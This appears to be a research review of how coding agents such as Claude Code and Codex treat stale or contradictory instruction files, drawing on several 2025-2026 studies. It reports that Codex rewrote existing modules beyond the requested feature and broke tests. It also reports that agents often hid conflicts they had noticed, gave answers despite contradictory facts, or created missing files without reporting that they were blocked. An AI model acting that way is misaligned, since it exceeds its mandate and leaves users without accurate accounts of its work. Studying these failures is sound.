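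The researchers gave the projects to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and to Codex, running GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on each project four times, twice with the project's instruction file alone and twice with an extra sentence telling it to follow the code. Of the 320 runs, the table shows the 160 without the extra sentence.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the stale file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
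| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Across both agents, 90.1% of choices matched the stale file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. Both agents usually followed the file in 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. The exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

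Claude Code nearly always told the user about the conflict. In one reply, it treated the code as the problem and listed four existing files whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md".

Codex mentioned the conflict in its final reply in only two runs, but it may have noticed it in many more. In 20 runs it rewrote existing modules to match the file, typically removing about 200 lines from nine files, so it had evidently seen the difference.

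After each run, the researchers restored the project's original tests and ran them. The tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs with rewrites. In one, Codex had replaced a data type called `Column` with plain text constants, as the file required, and the tests could no longer find `Column`. A failure doesn't prove that the new code was bad, since a team that converted its code on purpose would expect to update some tests. But the user had asked only for one new feature.

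### From an instruction file to an instruction

Xu and Wu explain this behaviour in three steps. First, people word descriptions of the code as commands. The line about `print`, for example, still reads as an order after the project has moved to `logging`.

The agent's software also presents the two sources differently. It puts the instruction file in a user message and the code in tool output. Anthropic places that message directly after the system prompt, which sets out the agent's general behaviour, and Claude Code introduces the file with a notice that includes the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex makes the same distinction without the emphatic notice, and it followed the stale files slightly more often than Claude Code did, so the notice can't be essential.

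The last step is training models to defer to more privileged sources when instructions conflict, as *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed. The paper compared language models to a computer on which every program, including a stranger's, has full control. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, puts tool messages in a category called "No Authority". Xu and Wu argue that this protection against hidden orders in web pages also makes a model discount the code in the project it is working on.

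The argument depends on what counts as a conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give a precise version of the hierarchy that OpenAI uses in training:

1. Let B be the set of all possible responses.
2. Take the sources in order: system, developer, user, tool.
3. For each source, let C be the set of responses that satisfy its instructions.
4. If B and C overlap, replace B with the overlap. If they don't, leave B as it is and ignore that source's conflicting instructions.

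Suppose the instruction file requires `print`. Once the model reaches the user's level, B contains only responses that use `print`. The model then opens a module that uses `logging`. The module contains no instruction that would rule out any of these responses, so B stays the same and the model uses `print`. The file hasn't outranked the code, because the code gave no competing instruction. A comment in the module such as "Always use `logging` here" would have created a conflict for the hierarchy to settle. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) likewise defines the hierarchy in terms of which instruction prevails.

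Xu and Wu's explanation therefore works only if training models to rank instructions also makes them discount facts. It may do so, but Guo and colleagues' training tasks don't test this. In a typical task, a high-ranking message tells the model to keep a PIN secret or to include a certain word, and a lower-ranking message is written to make it do otherwise.

At least two simpler explanations are possible. The model may follow the file because it is its only source of instructions. Or it may treat the file as evidence of what the team wants, and the code as not yet updated to match. Claude Code's remark that the existing files "go against CLAUDE.md" fits the second explanation well.

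Running the original and retrained versions of GPT-5-Mini on Xu and Wu's projects could help separate these explanations. Guo and colleagues trained the model on conflicts between instructions, which raised its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. If the ranking of sources is the cause, the retrained version should follow stale files more often than the original. No comparison of this kind seems to have been published.

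### One sentence that gives the code precedence

Xu and Wu placed their extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. Under this instruction, when a project's documentation disagreed with its code, the agent had to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and list each inconsistency in its final reply.

With this sentence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The share was 94.4% for Claude Code and 88.3% for Codex. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs, and Codex stopped rewriting existing code. The tests passed in every run, up from 89.4% of runs without the sentence.

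The agents could evidently find and copy the conventions in the code, so a lack of ability hadn't stopped them before. The order to report inconsistencies can't have made the difference for Claude Code, which had already been reporting them while following the file. Codex had rarely reported anything, so being told to look for inconsistencies may have helped it. Runs with only the half of the sentence about inconsistencies would have shown how much.

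The fix is weaker evidence for the proposed cause. Xu and Wu call the result consistent with the file prevailing because it is an instruction, but the simpler explanations predict the same result. The sentence used in the fix is also an instruction, so a model that simply follows instructions would obey it. A model that had been guessing what the team wanted would now have a direct statement from the user. The *Model Spec* also lets a higher-ranking instruction give authority to tool output, which is roughly what the sentence does for the code.

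The sentence was in the user's personal file, yet it prevailed over lines in the project's file, even though Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* gives a project's rules priority over a user's personal rules. Xu and Wu argue that it prevailed because it addresses this exact kind of disagreement, while a line about `print` doesn't mention any. That seems right, but it means an instruction's content matters as well as its source.

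### The same sentence during a planned migration

In all 40 projects the instruction file was outdated, so following the code was always correct. At the start of a migration, the code is the outdated source. Suppose a team has just written "Use httpx, not requests" in its instruction file, while every existing module still uses `requests`. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence would follow the code and write the new feature with `requests`, leaving the team with one more module to convert.

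| Situation | If the agent follows the file | If the agent follows the code |
|---|---|---|
| The team has finished moving to `httpx`, but the file still requires `requests` | It adds the old library | It adds the new library |
| The team has just decided to move to `httpx`, but the code still uses `requests` | It adds the new library | It adds the old library |

In both situations the file names one library and the code uses the other. An agent that looks only at that disagreement can't tell the situations apart, so any fixed order of precedence will be wrong in one of them. Partway through a migration, "follow the code" is also ambiguous, because some modules use the old library and others use the new one.

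Planned changes like this are not rare. Most of the broken dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian found were already broken when they were written, so when code breaks a dependency rule, following the code would probably be wrong more often than right. In the project that was removing MUI, an agent that followed the code would add another MUI import.

Nobody seems to have tested the sentence on a migration, so this is a prediction from its wording. Agents might still follow the MUI rule because it explains why the code contradicts it. If agents favour the instruction that most directly addresses the case, as Xu and Wu suggest, they could follow "we are actively removing it" over a general preference for existing code. They would be less likely to follow a bare "Do not import MUI".

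The sentence could also weaken a prohibition. Suppose the payments team finds that three old modules log customers' card numbers, and adds a rule against it. Until somebody fixes those modules, the documentation and the code disagree, and an agent that copied the modules would repeat the mistake the rule was meant to prevent. The agent might decide that logging card numbers isn't a "convention", but the sentence leaves that judgement to the agent.

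The instruction to report inconsistencies is safer, because a report is useful whether the rule or the code is out of date. If the agent reports that the new module uses `requests` despite the rule, a reviewer can ask for a correction. But during a migration that lasts months, every task could produce the same report, and reviewers might stop reading it.

To choose correctly, the agent has to find out whether the rule or the code is out of date. Dates in the project's version history often help, as does a note that a migration is under way. OpenAI tells its models to consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its wording, which is a good reason to look for such evidence. If there is none, the agent should ask.

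### Correct, missing and wrong standards

Every project in Xu and Wu's experiment had an instruction file, so the results don't show what the agents would have done without one. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues included that comparison in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026). They wrote ten coding rules in a file called STYLE.md and asked agents to add a series of small functions to a project. One rule covered whether to calculate money in whole cents or in floating-point numbers, which can cause rounding errors.

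The researchers first made the existing code contradict either four of the rules or all ten. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the written standard on every contested decision. They did so even when the standard required the worse practice and the code showed the better one, which rules out the possibility that they were writing sensible code that happened to match the standard. With 39 trials, the true rate of full compliance could be as low as 91%.

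Mohammadi and colleagues then compared three versions of the project, running ten trials of each. They measured how often the agents wrote the form the researchers considered better.

| Written standard | Decisions scored | Better form chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and in agreement with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| None, with only the code to show the better form | 1,065 | 33% |
| Wrong, and in conflict with the code | 1,195 | 0% |

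In the middle row, no written standard competed with the code, but the agents still copied the code's better form only a third of the time. Competing instructions therefore don't seem to be the only reason agents neglect the code. Besides cancelling a stale rule, telling an agent to follow the code may make it pay attention to conventions it would otherwise have ignored.

Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md automatically but not STYLE.md, so the agents presumably opened the standard with the same tools they used to read the code. If so, both arrived as tool output, and the agents still followed the standard every time. However, the tasks apparently included an instruction to reread the standard, which could have given it the authority of an instruction.

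Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the agents followed the standard because of its authority, because it was prose, or because of the order in which they read things. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence against the reading-order explanation. In their pilot study of conflicts between written rules, the rule nearest the end of the prompt was not reliably followed.

The studies' results also differ on rules about money. Mohammadi and colleagues' agents used floating-point amounts whenever the standard required them, while Claude Code often ignored the rules about money in Xu and Wu's instruction files. The tasks were different and the models probably were too, so it is hard to say why.

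Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. Their figures support this if every rule in the file is wrong, but most real files contain a mixture of right and wrong rules. When the code contradicted only some of the rules, the agents kept following the others. If each rule acts separately, a file in which a share p of the rules is wrong would produce the better form in 1 − p of decisions, compared with 0.33 for no file. By that rough calculation, the file is worth keeping until about two-thirds of its rules are wrong. But the calculation treats all rules as equally important, and one wrong rule about money could do more harm than several about names. Deleting or correcting individual lines avoids the choice between keeping and deleting the whole file.

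### Three stale lines from real projects

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the conflicting rules themselves. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) instead used three stale lines from active open-source projects. Each line was correct until somebody moved part of the project, and it stayed in its file through at least two later edits.

The line from pyflow, a program that analyses Python code, gave the command `pytest tests/ifds` for running a group of tests, but by July 2026 those tests had moved to another folder. The line from aghub, a Rust project, was part of a procedure for adding a component and named a folder that no longer existed. The line from cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, gave the old location of a piece of code.

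The researchers introduced 22 small bugs and asked Claude Code to fix them, with either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model. They left the stale line in place, corrected it or removed it, and repeated each combination five to seven times, for 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| Line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
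| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used a stale line when it covered something the task required. Every pyflow fix ended with running the tests, so agents used the old command in nearly every session. None of the cog tasks required the file whose listed location was wrong, and no agent looked for it. This shows only that the wrong location was harmless for those six bugs.

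In the aghub tasks, how often agents went to the old folder depended on the bug report. When the report described the problem only in general terms, they went there in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function and gave its current location, Haiku still went to the old folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20. Removing the outdated rule didn't always help, because some agents guessed the old folder from the project's layout.

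The stale test command often failed without appearing to. The folder was gone, so `pytest` found no tests and stopped with an error. But the agents had passed its output through `tail` or `head`, which show only the last or first few lines. A shell normally reports whether the last program in such a chain succeeded, and `tail` had succeeded. In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one attempt ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these attempts as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its own fix ran no tests.

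The printed output usually included a message that no tests had run, and the agents generally tried again. They fixed the bug in nearly every run, whether or not the line was stale. For four of the pyflow bugs, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced exactly the same fix, so nobody could have detected the stale line from the finished code.

Sonnet did more work with the stale command, making about 7.8 tool calls per pyflow run, compared with 5.8 with the corrected one. It also made 7.8 with the command removed, since it had to work out for itself how to run the tests. The researchers call the difference exploratory because they added the analysis after fixing the study's plan, and it was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons. They found no clear difference for Haiku or for the other two projects. Two extra tool calls are a small burden in one run,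 but every later session that uses the stale command may repeat them.

Agents used an old path in 133 runs. They found the right place in 130 of them, usually within a few calls, but mentioned the mismatch in the final reply in only 21 of the 133. They never suggested correcting the file, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Haiku sometimes pointed out other outdated passages in aghub's file but left them alone because they weren't part of the bug.

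That restraint is defensible, since the user had asked for a bug fix. But somebody else then has to repair the file, and they first have to hear about the problem. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), a study of how coding agents use documentation, found no case of an agent checking documentation against the code.

### Why coding conventions and broken paths give different results

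If a rule tells an agent to run tests in a folder that doesn't exist, the agent gets an error or an empty result, and it can usually find the right folder by searching the project. But following a wrong convention causes no error. Python accepts `print` in a project that uses `logging`, so an agent following a stale rule to use `print` can leave those calls in the finished code.

The right answers also come from different sources. An agent can find the tests by looking at the project, but it can't tell from the code whether the team wants `print` or `logging`, since the code might be either the new standard or what the team is trying to replace. A program can flag a missing path without knowing the team's plans, although some missing paths are only examples.

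Part of the contrast comes from the experiments' design. Xu and Wu's features forced the agent to choose a convention several times in every run, so it always had to deal with the stale rules. Mehtiyev and colleagues included tasks that never touched the stale line. The cog result therefore doesn't mean that agents resist outdated locations better than outdated conventions.

Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 reported nearly every conflict over conventions, but only 17 of its 71 encounters with old paths. All 17 were in pyflow runs where the bug report named the faulty function, and the agent usually came across the broken command while checking its fix. In the 20 pyflow runs with a vaguer report, it came across the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it. Perhaps an agent is more likely to report a problem that affects the work it is about to hand over. An old path leaves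 nothing in the code to explain once the agent has found the right folder.

Recovery also depends on whether the project still contains the right information. In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues deleted files containing values that the agents needed and left no copy. In all eight trials, Claude Code with an Opus model reported that it couldn't proceed. With a Haiku model, it reported this once and created the missing files in three trials. Codex, running GPT-5, never reported that it was blocked. Mehtiyev and colleagues deliberately chose paths that had moved, so their agents had new locations to find.

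Some stale rules point to things that still exist but that nobody should use. Vasilopoulos (2026) describes one in *Codified Context*, from a multiplayer game he built with Claude Code. The project had moved its characters' combat statistics to a new system, but a specification still described the old fields. An agent followed the specification and connected the damage calculations to the old system. The code looked correct, and the error surfaced only in testing. A check for missing names would have passed, and an agent told to follow the existing code might have found both systems.

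The payments rules include all of these cases. If the file still had "Write new payments to Atlas" after the switch, an agent that obeyed it would get an error, because Atlas is read-only, and could then look for the right system. The approval limit of 500 causes no error whether it is in dollars or cents, so an agent would probably obey it like a coding convention. The false statement that Beacon holds the old payments is most like pyflow's test command. A search of Beacon for a payment from 2024 would run normally and return nothing, and the agent would have to recognise the empty result as a sign that the rule was wrong.

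## How models handle rules that contradict each other

An agent can still obey a rule that conflicts with the code. After a bulk replacement, it may be unable to comply, because the payments team's file now contains one rule requiring agents to write to Beacon and another forbidding it. The model then has to notice the contradiction, decide what to do and, ideally, tell somebody. Experiments suggest that models notice contradictions fairly well when asked to look for them, but often say nothing when they meet one in the middle of a task.

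### Contradictions in a sentence, between rules and with the facts

The contradictions in the replaced payments rules differ in how much a reader has to know to see them.

| Where the contradiction lies | Example | What a model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one sentence | Rule 3: "Beacon, not Beacon, is the authoritative record." | Read the sentence for its meaning |
| Between two rules | Rule 1: "Write new payments to Beacon." Rule 2: "Never write to Beacon, which is in testing." | Compare the rules and see that they concern the same action |
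| Between a rule and its environment | Rule 5: "Ask a person to approve any payment to Beacon above 500." | Find out that Beacon takes cents, and that the team meant dollars |

Comparing rules gets harder as a file grows, since six rules make 15 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Two rules can also contradict each other while sharing few words. For example, "Store each new payment in Beacon" clashes with a ban on writing to Beacon, although it doesn't contain the word "write".

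An agent can follow the approval limit exactly as written, so the limit isn't strictly a contradiction, but it no longer requires what the team wanted.

### Detecting a conflict and reporting it

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models can detect conflicting requirements and whether they mention them. The team wrote 100 ordinary requests by hand, such as one for an email asking a software developer for a product demonstration. GPT-4o added requirements on content, wording, length, format and style, then wrote others that contradicted them. One email, for example, had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human annotators corrected the results and revised or removed doubtful conflicts.

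The researchers created 864 test cases, each by adding one contradictory requirement to the end of a request. They mixed these with the original conflict-free requests and asked 18 models whether each request contained a conflict. They scored the answers with F1, which falls when a model misses conflicts or reports ones that aren't there. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 67.1%, showing almost no ability to tell conflicting requests from conflict-free ones, since a program that always answered yes would have scored about 66%.

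Some models did worse when the conflicting requirements were of different types, such as a required phrase and a required tone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% on conflicts within one type and 74.6% on conflicts between types. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the difference was less than two points.

The researchers then gave six models requests with one to six conflicts and let them answer as usual. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o produced the email or story without mentioning any problem in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it told the user about the conflict in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36%, and in 9% it chose between the requirements itself and said so.

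The strongest models mentioned conflicts more often when requests contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of its responses to requests with one or two conflicts and in 64% with five or six. A model may therefore be less likely to report a problem in a file with a single reversed rule than in one that a replacement has damaged throughout.

He and colleagues also tried adding an instruction that told the models to look for conflicts and ask about them. This worked immediately, but the models also began to question requests that had nothing wrong with them.

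| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the extra instruction | With the extra instruction | Asked about a request that had no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

Most teams would soon delete an instruction that made their agent ask a needless question in every fourth task.

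### Whether newer models report more

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest studies from this year tested different kinds of conflict, mostly on smaller models.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, gave tax cases to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They inserted a contradiction into each case, such as a married couple filing both jointly and separately in the same year. A model could return an amount of tax, or a blank if the facts didn't determine one. The four models that were good at calculating tax returned a blank for at most 15% of the contradictory cases. In 63% to 76% of them, they gave roughly the amount that would have been right without the contradiction. But when asked only to check the facts, the same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

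Some models from 2026 therefore still often failed to report contradictions they had found. The test was strict because a model could signal a problem only with a blank, and it used contradictory facts rather than contradictory rules. But when a necessary fact was missing, the same models almost never answered as if nothing were wrong, so they evidently could use the blank.

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum et al., 2026) tested conflicting instructions with equal authority. Five small and medium-sized models were each given two opposing roles in one system prompt, such as buyer and seller, or helpful and cautious. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models raised a conflict in 96% of their answers. In ordinary tasks, they followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of answers. Half the answers to these tasks mentioned no tension, and only 7% stated that the model couldn't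 satisfy both roles.

Some of that silence is reasonable, because a sensible answer can often be both helpful and cautious. An agent can't both write to Beacon and never write to it, but models also miss conflicts between definite requirements. According to *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), when models simply answered a user's new request, they often had failed to recognise that it was incompatible with an earlier one.

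The most encouraging result is from Xu and Wu. Their Claude Code runs reported nearly every conflict between a stale rule and the code, although their Codex runs almost never did. The gap has nearly closed for one product and one kind of conflict, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it has narrowed in general.

### Why ranking sources can't settle a conflict inside one file

An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by source, so it can't choose between the order to write to Beacon and the ban on doing so, which come from the same file. Because no response can satisfy both, the procedure that Guo and colleagues describe would ignore the correct order along with the outdated ban, leaving the agent with no rule about where to write the payment.

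A team could instead rank the rules within the file. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow such a ranking. Its benchmark, published in April, has 853 tasks. About half are short programming problems, and the rest use prompts from 46 real agents. Each conflicting instruction has a number, and the model should follow the one with the lowest number. A programming task might include instructions to indent by two spaces at level 7, by four spaces at level 3 and with tabs at level 11, along with similar sets of conflicting instructions about names or quotation marks.

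Each task had up to 12 levels, which the researchers assigned at random so that a model couldn't guess the winning instruction from its content or position. A model passed only if it followed every winning instruction and, in the programming tasks, wrote working code.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 13 models, passed 42.7% of the tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 at 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 33.2%. In a separate comparison on the programming tasks, scores fell by 7 to 24 percentage points when the researchers went from 6 levels without conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts, keeping the number of winning instructions the same. More reasoning helped a good deal. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% with reasoning off and 60.9% at its high setting.

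The all-or-nothing scoring makes these results look worse than they are. A programming task has six winning instructions on average, and a model that followed each one 90% of the time would pass only about 53% of such tasks if its errors were independent. Newer models would probably do better.

Better benchmark scores wouldn't help the payments team much, though, because the benchmark tells the model how the instructions rank. Anyone who knew to rank the instruction to write to Beacon above the ban would also know to delete the ban. When instructions have the same rank, Zhang and colleagues tell the model to follow the later one, but in the payments file that is the ban, which is the wrong choice. Ranking also can't fix "Beacon, not Beacon", because it is a single rule.

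Without a rule for breaking ties, the order of the lines affects which one a model follows, but studies disagree on whether models favor the earlier or the later one. In *ConInstruct*, models were more likely to satisfy the later of two conflicting requirements. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that models followed the first of two conflicting lines in a message between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the setup. A team therefore can't rely on position in the file to make a model follow the newer rule.

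### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". The same applies when a user's personal rules contradict a project's rules. An earlier version of the documentation gave the project's rules priority, but under the current one, neither set overrides the other.

The documentation recommends keeping each instruction file under 200 lines and periodically reviewing the files for outdated or conflicting instructions. Contradictions seem to be more common in longer files. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files of 100 popular projects. Of the files with confirmed contradictions, 81% had at least 200 lines, compared with 42% of all the files. This may be simply because longer files have more pairs of rules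 that could clash.

Claude Code's audit command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, checks skills as well as instruction files. It lists the problems it finds and proposes edits, but changes nothing until the user asks. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published figures on how many contradictions the command finds or how often it is wrong.

Contradictory instructions also use up GPT-5's reasoning, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*. The model tries to reconcile them instead of picking one at random, so they can hurt its performance more than that of other models. In the guide's example, an assistant books medical appointments. One line of its prompt forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent, while another tells it to assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. The prompt also requires the assistant to look up the patient's profile before doing anything else,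 but in an emergency it must immediately tell the patient to call 911. Each line is plausible by itself, so the conflicts appear only when someone compares them.

OpenAI fixes the emergency conflict by adding an exception under which the assistant skips the lookup. This works because both rules are right most of the time. An exception wouldn't resolve the conflict between the order and the ban about Beacon, because the ban is out of date.

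OpenAI's later guide to GPT-5.1 also recommends checking for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement using the new prompt optimizer* presents a tool that removes contradictions automatically. This may save time, but a tool that has only the prompt can't determine whether to remove the order to write to Beacon or the ban on doing so.

Both companies leave most of this work to whoever writes the rules, and some of the advice makes an agent less likely to ask for help. OpenAI suggests that developers who want an agent to work more independently tell it never to stop because of uncertainty, but to act on the most reasonable assumption and document it afterwards. An agent with that instruction would decide for itself whether to write to Beacon, and might mention the decision only after making the payment. OpenAI's guide does recommend that agents ask more readily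 before using payment tools.

### Comparing four ways to find contradictions

In the table, "measured" marks a result from an experiment, and "reasoned" marks a conclusion drawn from how the method works.

| Method | Inside one sentence | Between two rules | With the environment | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the old name | No (reasoned) | No (reasoned) | No (reasoned) | Correct statements about the old system (reasoned) |
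| Reference checker | No (reasoned) | No (reasoned) | No, unless a name is missing (reasoned) | 12 of 50 flagged names (measured) |
| Asking a model to find contradictions | Very likely (reasoned) | Often: 69% of contradictions in ordinary documents (measured) | Only if it has the missing fact (reasoned) | 12 of 28 reports on real instruction files; 13% of sound documents (measured) |
| Running tasks under the rules | Only if a task depends on the rule (reasoned) | Only if a task involves both rules (reasoned) | If a tester knows the right result (reasoned) | Failures with some other cause (reasoned) |

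After the replacement, neither a search for "Atlas" nor a reference checker finds any of the contradictions. A search for the same name on both sides of "not" would catch "Beacon, not Beacon" but miss "Beacon rather than Beacon".

Models can read for meaning, but they also report contradictions that don't exist. dos Santos and colleagues had a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, look for contradictions in their 100 instruction files. It reported 28, and one of the researchers confirmed 16. One confirmed case was a file that had instructions for agents to put components in `packages/ui/components` and, later, to create each new component in `packages/components`. The researchers reviewed only what the model had flagged, so the number it missed is unknown.

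Checking the rules in pairs is more systematic. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) did this with the system prompt of a February 2026 version of Claude Code, divided into 56 blocks. Each block was labeled by subject and by whether it required or prohibited something. Applying five kinds of check to every combination would have taken about 15,680 evaluations, but comparing only related blocks reduced this to between 100 and 200.

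The analysis found four direct contradictions. General instructions told the model to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list tool, while the instructions for saving code and proposing changes told it never to use that tool. A reader could treat the specific ban as an exception to the general rule, as lawyers often do, but the model had to infer this. Mason judges that an ordinary program could have caught 20 of the 21 problems in the analysis. That presumably depends on the labels, because the program must match differently worded rules about the same action.

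Mason also argues that an agent working under contradictory instructions can't detect the conflict itself, since it will smooth it over as it works. The tax experiment suggests a simpler solution than a separate system. Sadowski and Chudziak added one request for the same model to check the facts, and withheld the answer if it reported a contradiction. This stopped the six models from answering in 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases, and lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about five percentage points.

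To handle the approval limit, a model needs to know that Beacon takes cents, and a general warning that something has changed may not be enough. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) altered files just after an agent had read them. Claude Sonnet 5 answered correctly in 20 of 40 tasks with no warning, in 26 with an alert that the file had changed, and in all 40 when software refreshed the outdated text. The experiment concerned facts, but a model auditing the payments rules would probably also do better if it were told "Beacon takes amounts in cents" and not just that the switch had happened.

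Running tasks could reveal the limit without anyone reading the rule. If an agent asks for approval to make a 20-dollar payment, a tester who expected it to go through will want to know why. But the choice of task matters, because a payment of 3 or 600 dollars would give the expected result under either limit. And if a task involves both the order to write to Beacon and the ban, the agent may follow one without mentioning the conflict, so the run looks successful.

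No published study seems to have planted contradictions or reversed rules through a bulk edit and then measured whether agents catch them. The closest measurement is in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Sol read 891 news articles, encyclopedia entries and stories, about half of which contained a planted contradiction. It missed 31% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged 13% of the sound documents. If 16 in every 100 instruction files contain a contradiction, the number dos Santos and colleagues confirmed, an audit of 100 files with those error rates would produce about 11 correct reports and 11 false ones.

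GPT-6 Sol found 93% of the contradictions created by inserting a sentence, but only 53% of those created by replacing one. An insertion usually leaves the conflicting original statement in the document, while a replacement removes it, so the remaining evidence is probably weaker. Bulk replacement also changes sentences in place, which suggests that its errors could be among the harder ones to spot.

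Some of these contradictions should still be easier to find than the 53% implies. The model found 90% of the contradictions that involved a negation or a number, and "write" against "never write" is a negation. It also had to answer without explaining, and an agent with time to reason might do better. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could run a bulk replacement on real instruction files, identify the rules it broke, and count how many an agent reported during ordinary work and how many it found when asked to look.

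## Methods for updating rules by their purpose

An agent that has found a bad rule still has to decide what should replace it, which is hard when nobody wrote down the rule's purpose. Many maintainers avoid the decision by leaving the old rule in place and adding another below it.

### Why old instructions stay

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the version histories of 1,867 GitHub repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file rose by 226% after its first version. Maintainers seldom removed individual lines. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared in commits that removed at least three-quarters of a file, and the files then started growing again.

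People became less likely to delete a particular instruction on its own as it got older. Chakrabarti thinks this is because they forget why it is there. While somebody remembers, they can judge whether it is still needed, but after that nobody dares to remove it. If instructions mostly disappeared because projects had moved on, older ones should have been more likely to be deleted. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits Chakrabarti's explanation.

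The model behind this multiplies two chances:

h(a) ≈ s × e^(−ba)

Here h(a) is the chance that someone deletes an instruction at age a, counted in commits to the file. The chance that the instruction is surplus is s, and e^(−ba) is the chance that anyone still knows the reason for it. Fitting the model to the data gives an s of about 7% and a b of 0.222, so people forget half of the remaining reasons every 3.1 commits. The chance of deletion is about 6% one commit after the instruction is added and less than 1% after ten.

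Because the chance of removal shrinks so quickly, about three-quarters of all instructions would stay for good unless someone rewrote the whole file. If each commit adds A instructions, the file holds roughly 0.745 × A × t of them after t commits, even if the project needs no more rules than it did at the start.

A maintainer who has forgotten the reason for a line can't reliably recover it by deleting the line and seeing what breaks. If two instructions do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both does damage. To be certain, the maintainer would have to test every combination of instructions, and the median file has 39 instructions, which makes about 550 billion combinations.

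The field data don't measure what anyone remembered, so forgetting remains an inference. Old instructions might survive because they are good. Chakrabarti tested a version of that idea, in which people delete weak instructions early, and it fitted the data worse, but the test is indirect. The study also counts an instruction as surviving if its new wording is at least 70% similar to the old. "Never write to Beacon" and "Never write to Atlas" would probably count as the same instruction. The figures therefore show how people delete rules but little about how they revise them, because they miss most bulk replacements and many reversals.

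### Comments that record reasons

Only 0.9% of the instructions contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". Zarzycki found reasons far more often, but searched with language models rather than keywords. Files with at least one such phrase had a third fewer wholesale rewrites. This may be because careful teams both explain their rules and prune them, so Chakrabarti also ran an experiment.

The experiment used IFEval, a benchmark of requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or an exact number of sentences. One model, the maintainer, had to rediscover the hidden requirements by writing instructions for a second model. In each round, the second model answered a request under the current instructions, and a program checked two of the requirements. After a failure, the maintainer received a vague complaint, for example that the response had the wrong number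 of sentences, but wasn't told the right number. A new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds then took over. It could add or delete instructions but not reword them.

In one version, maintainers attached a comment to every instruction. Later maintainers could read the comments, but the second model never saw them. Each comment used a fixed format that listed the failure that prompted the instruction, a guess at the requirement, the result that would prove the guess wrong, and any guesses already ruled out. The table shows the results after 51 rounds on 184 tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in both roles.

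| Comments | Instructions at the end | Excess over IFEval's own instructions | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic remarks from a fixed list | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Reasons for each instruction | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

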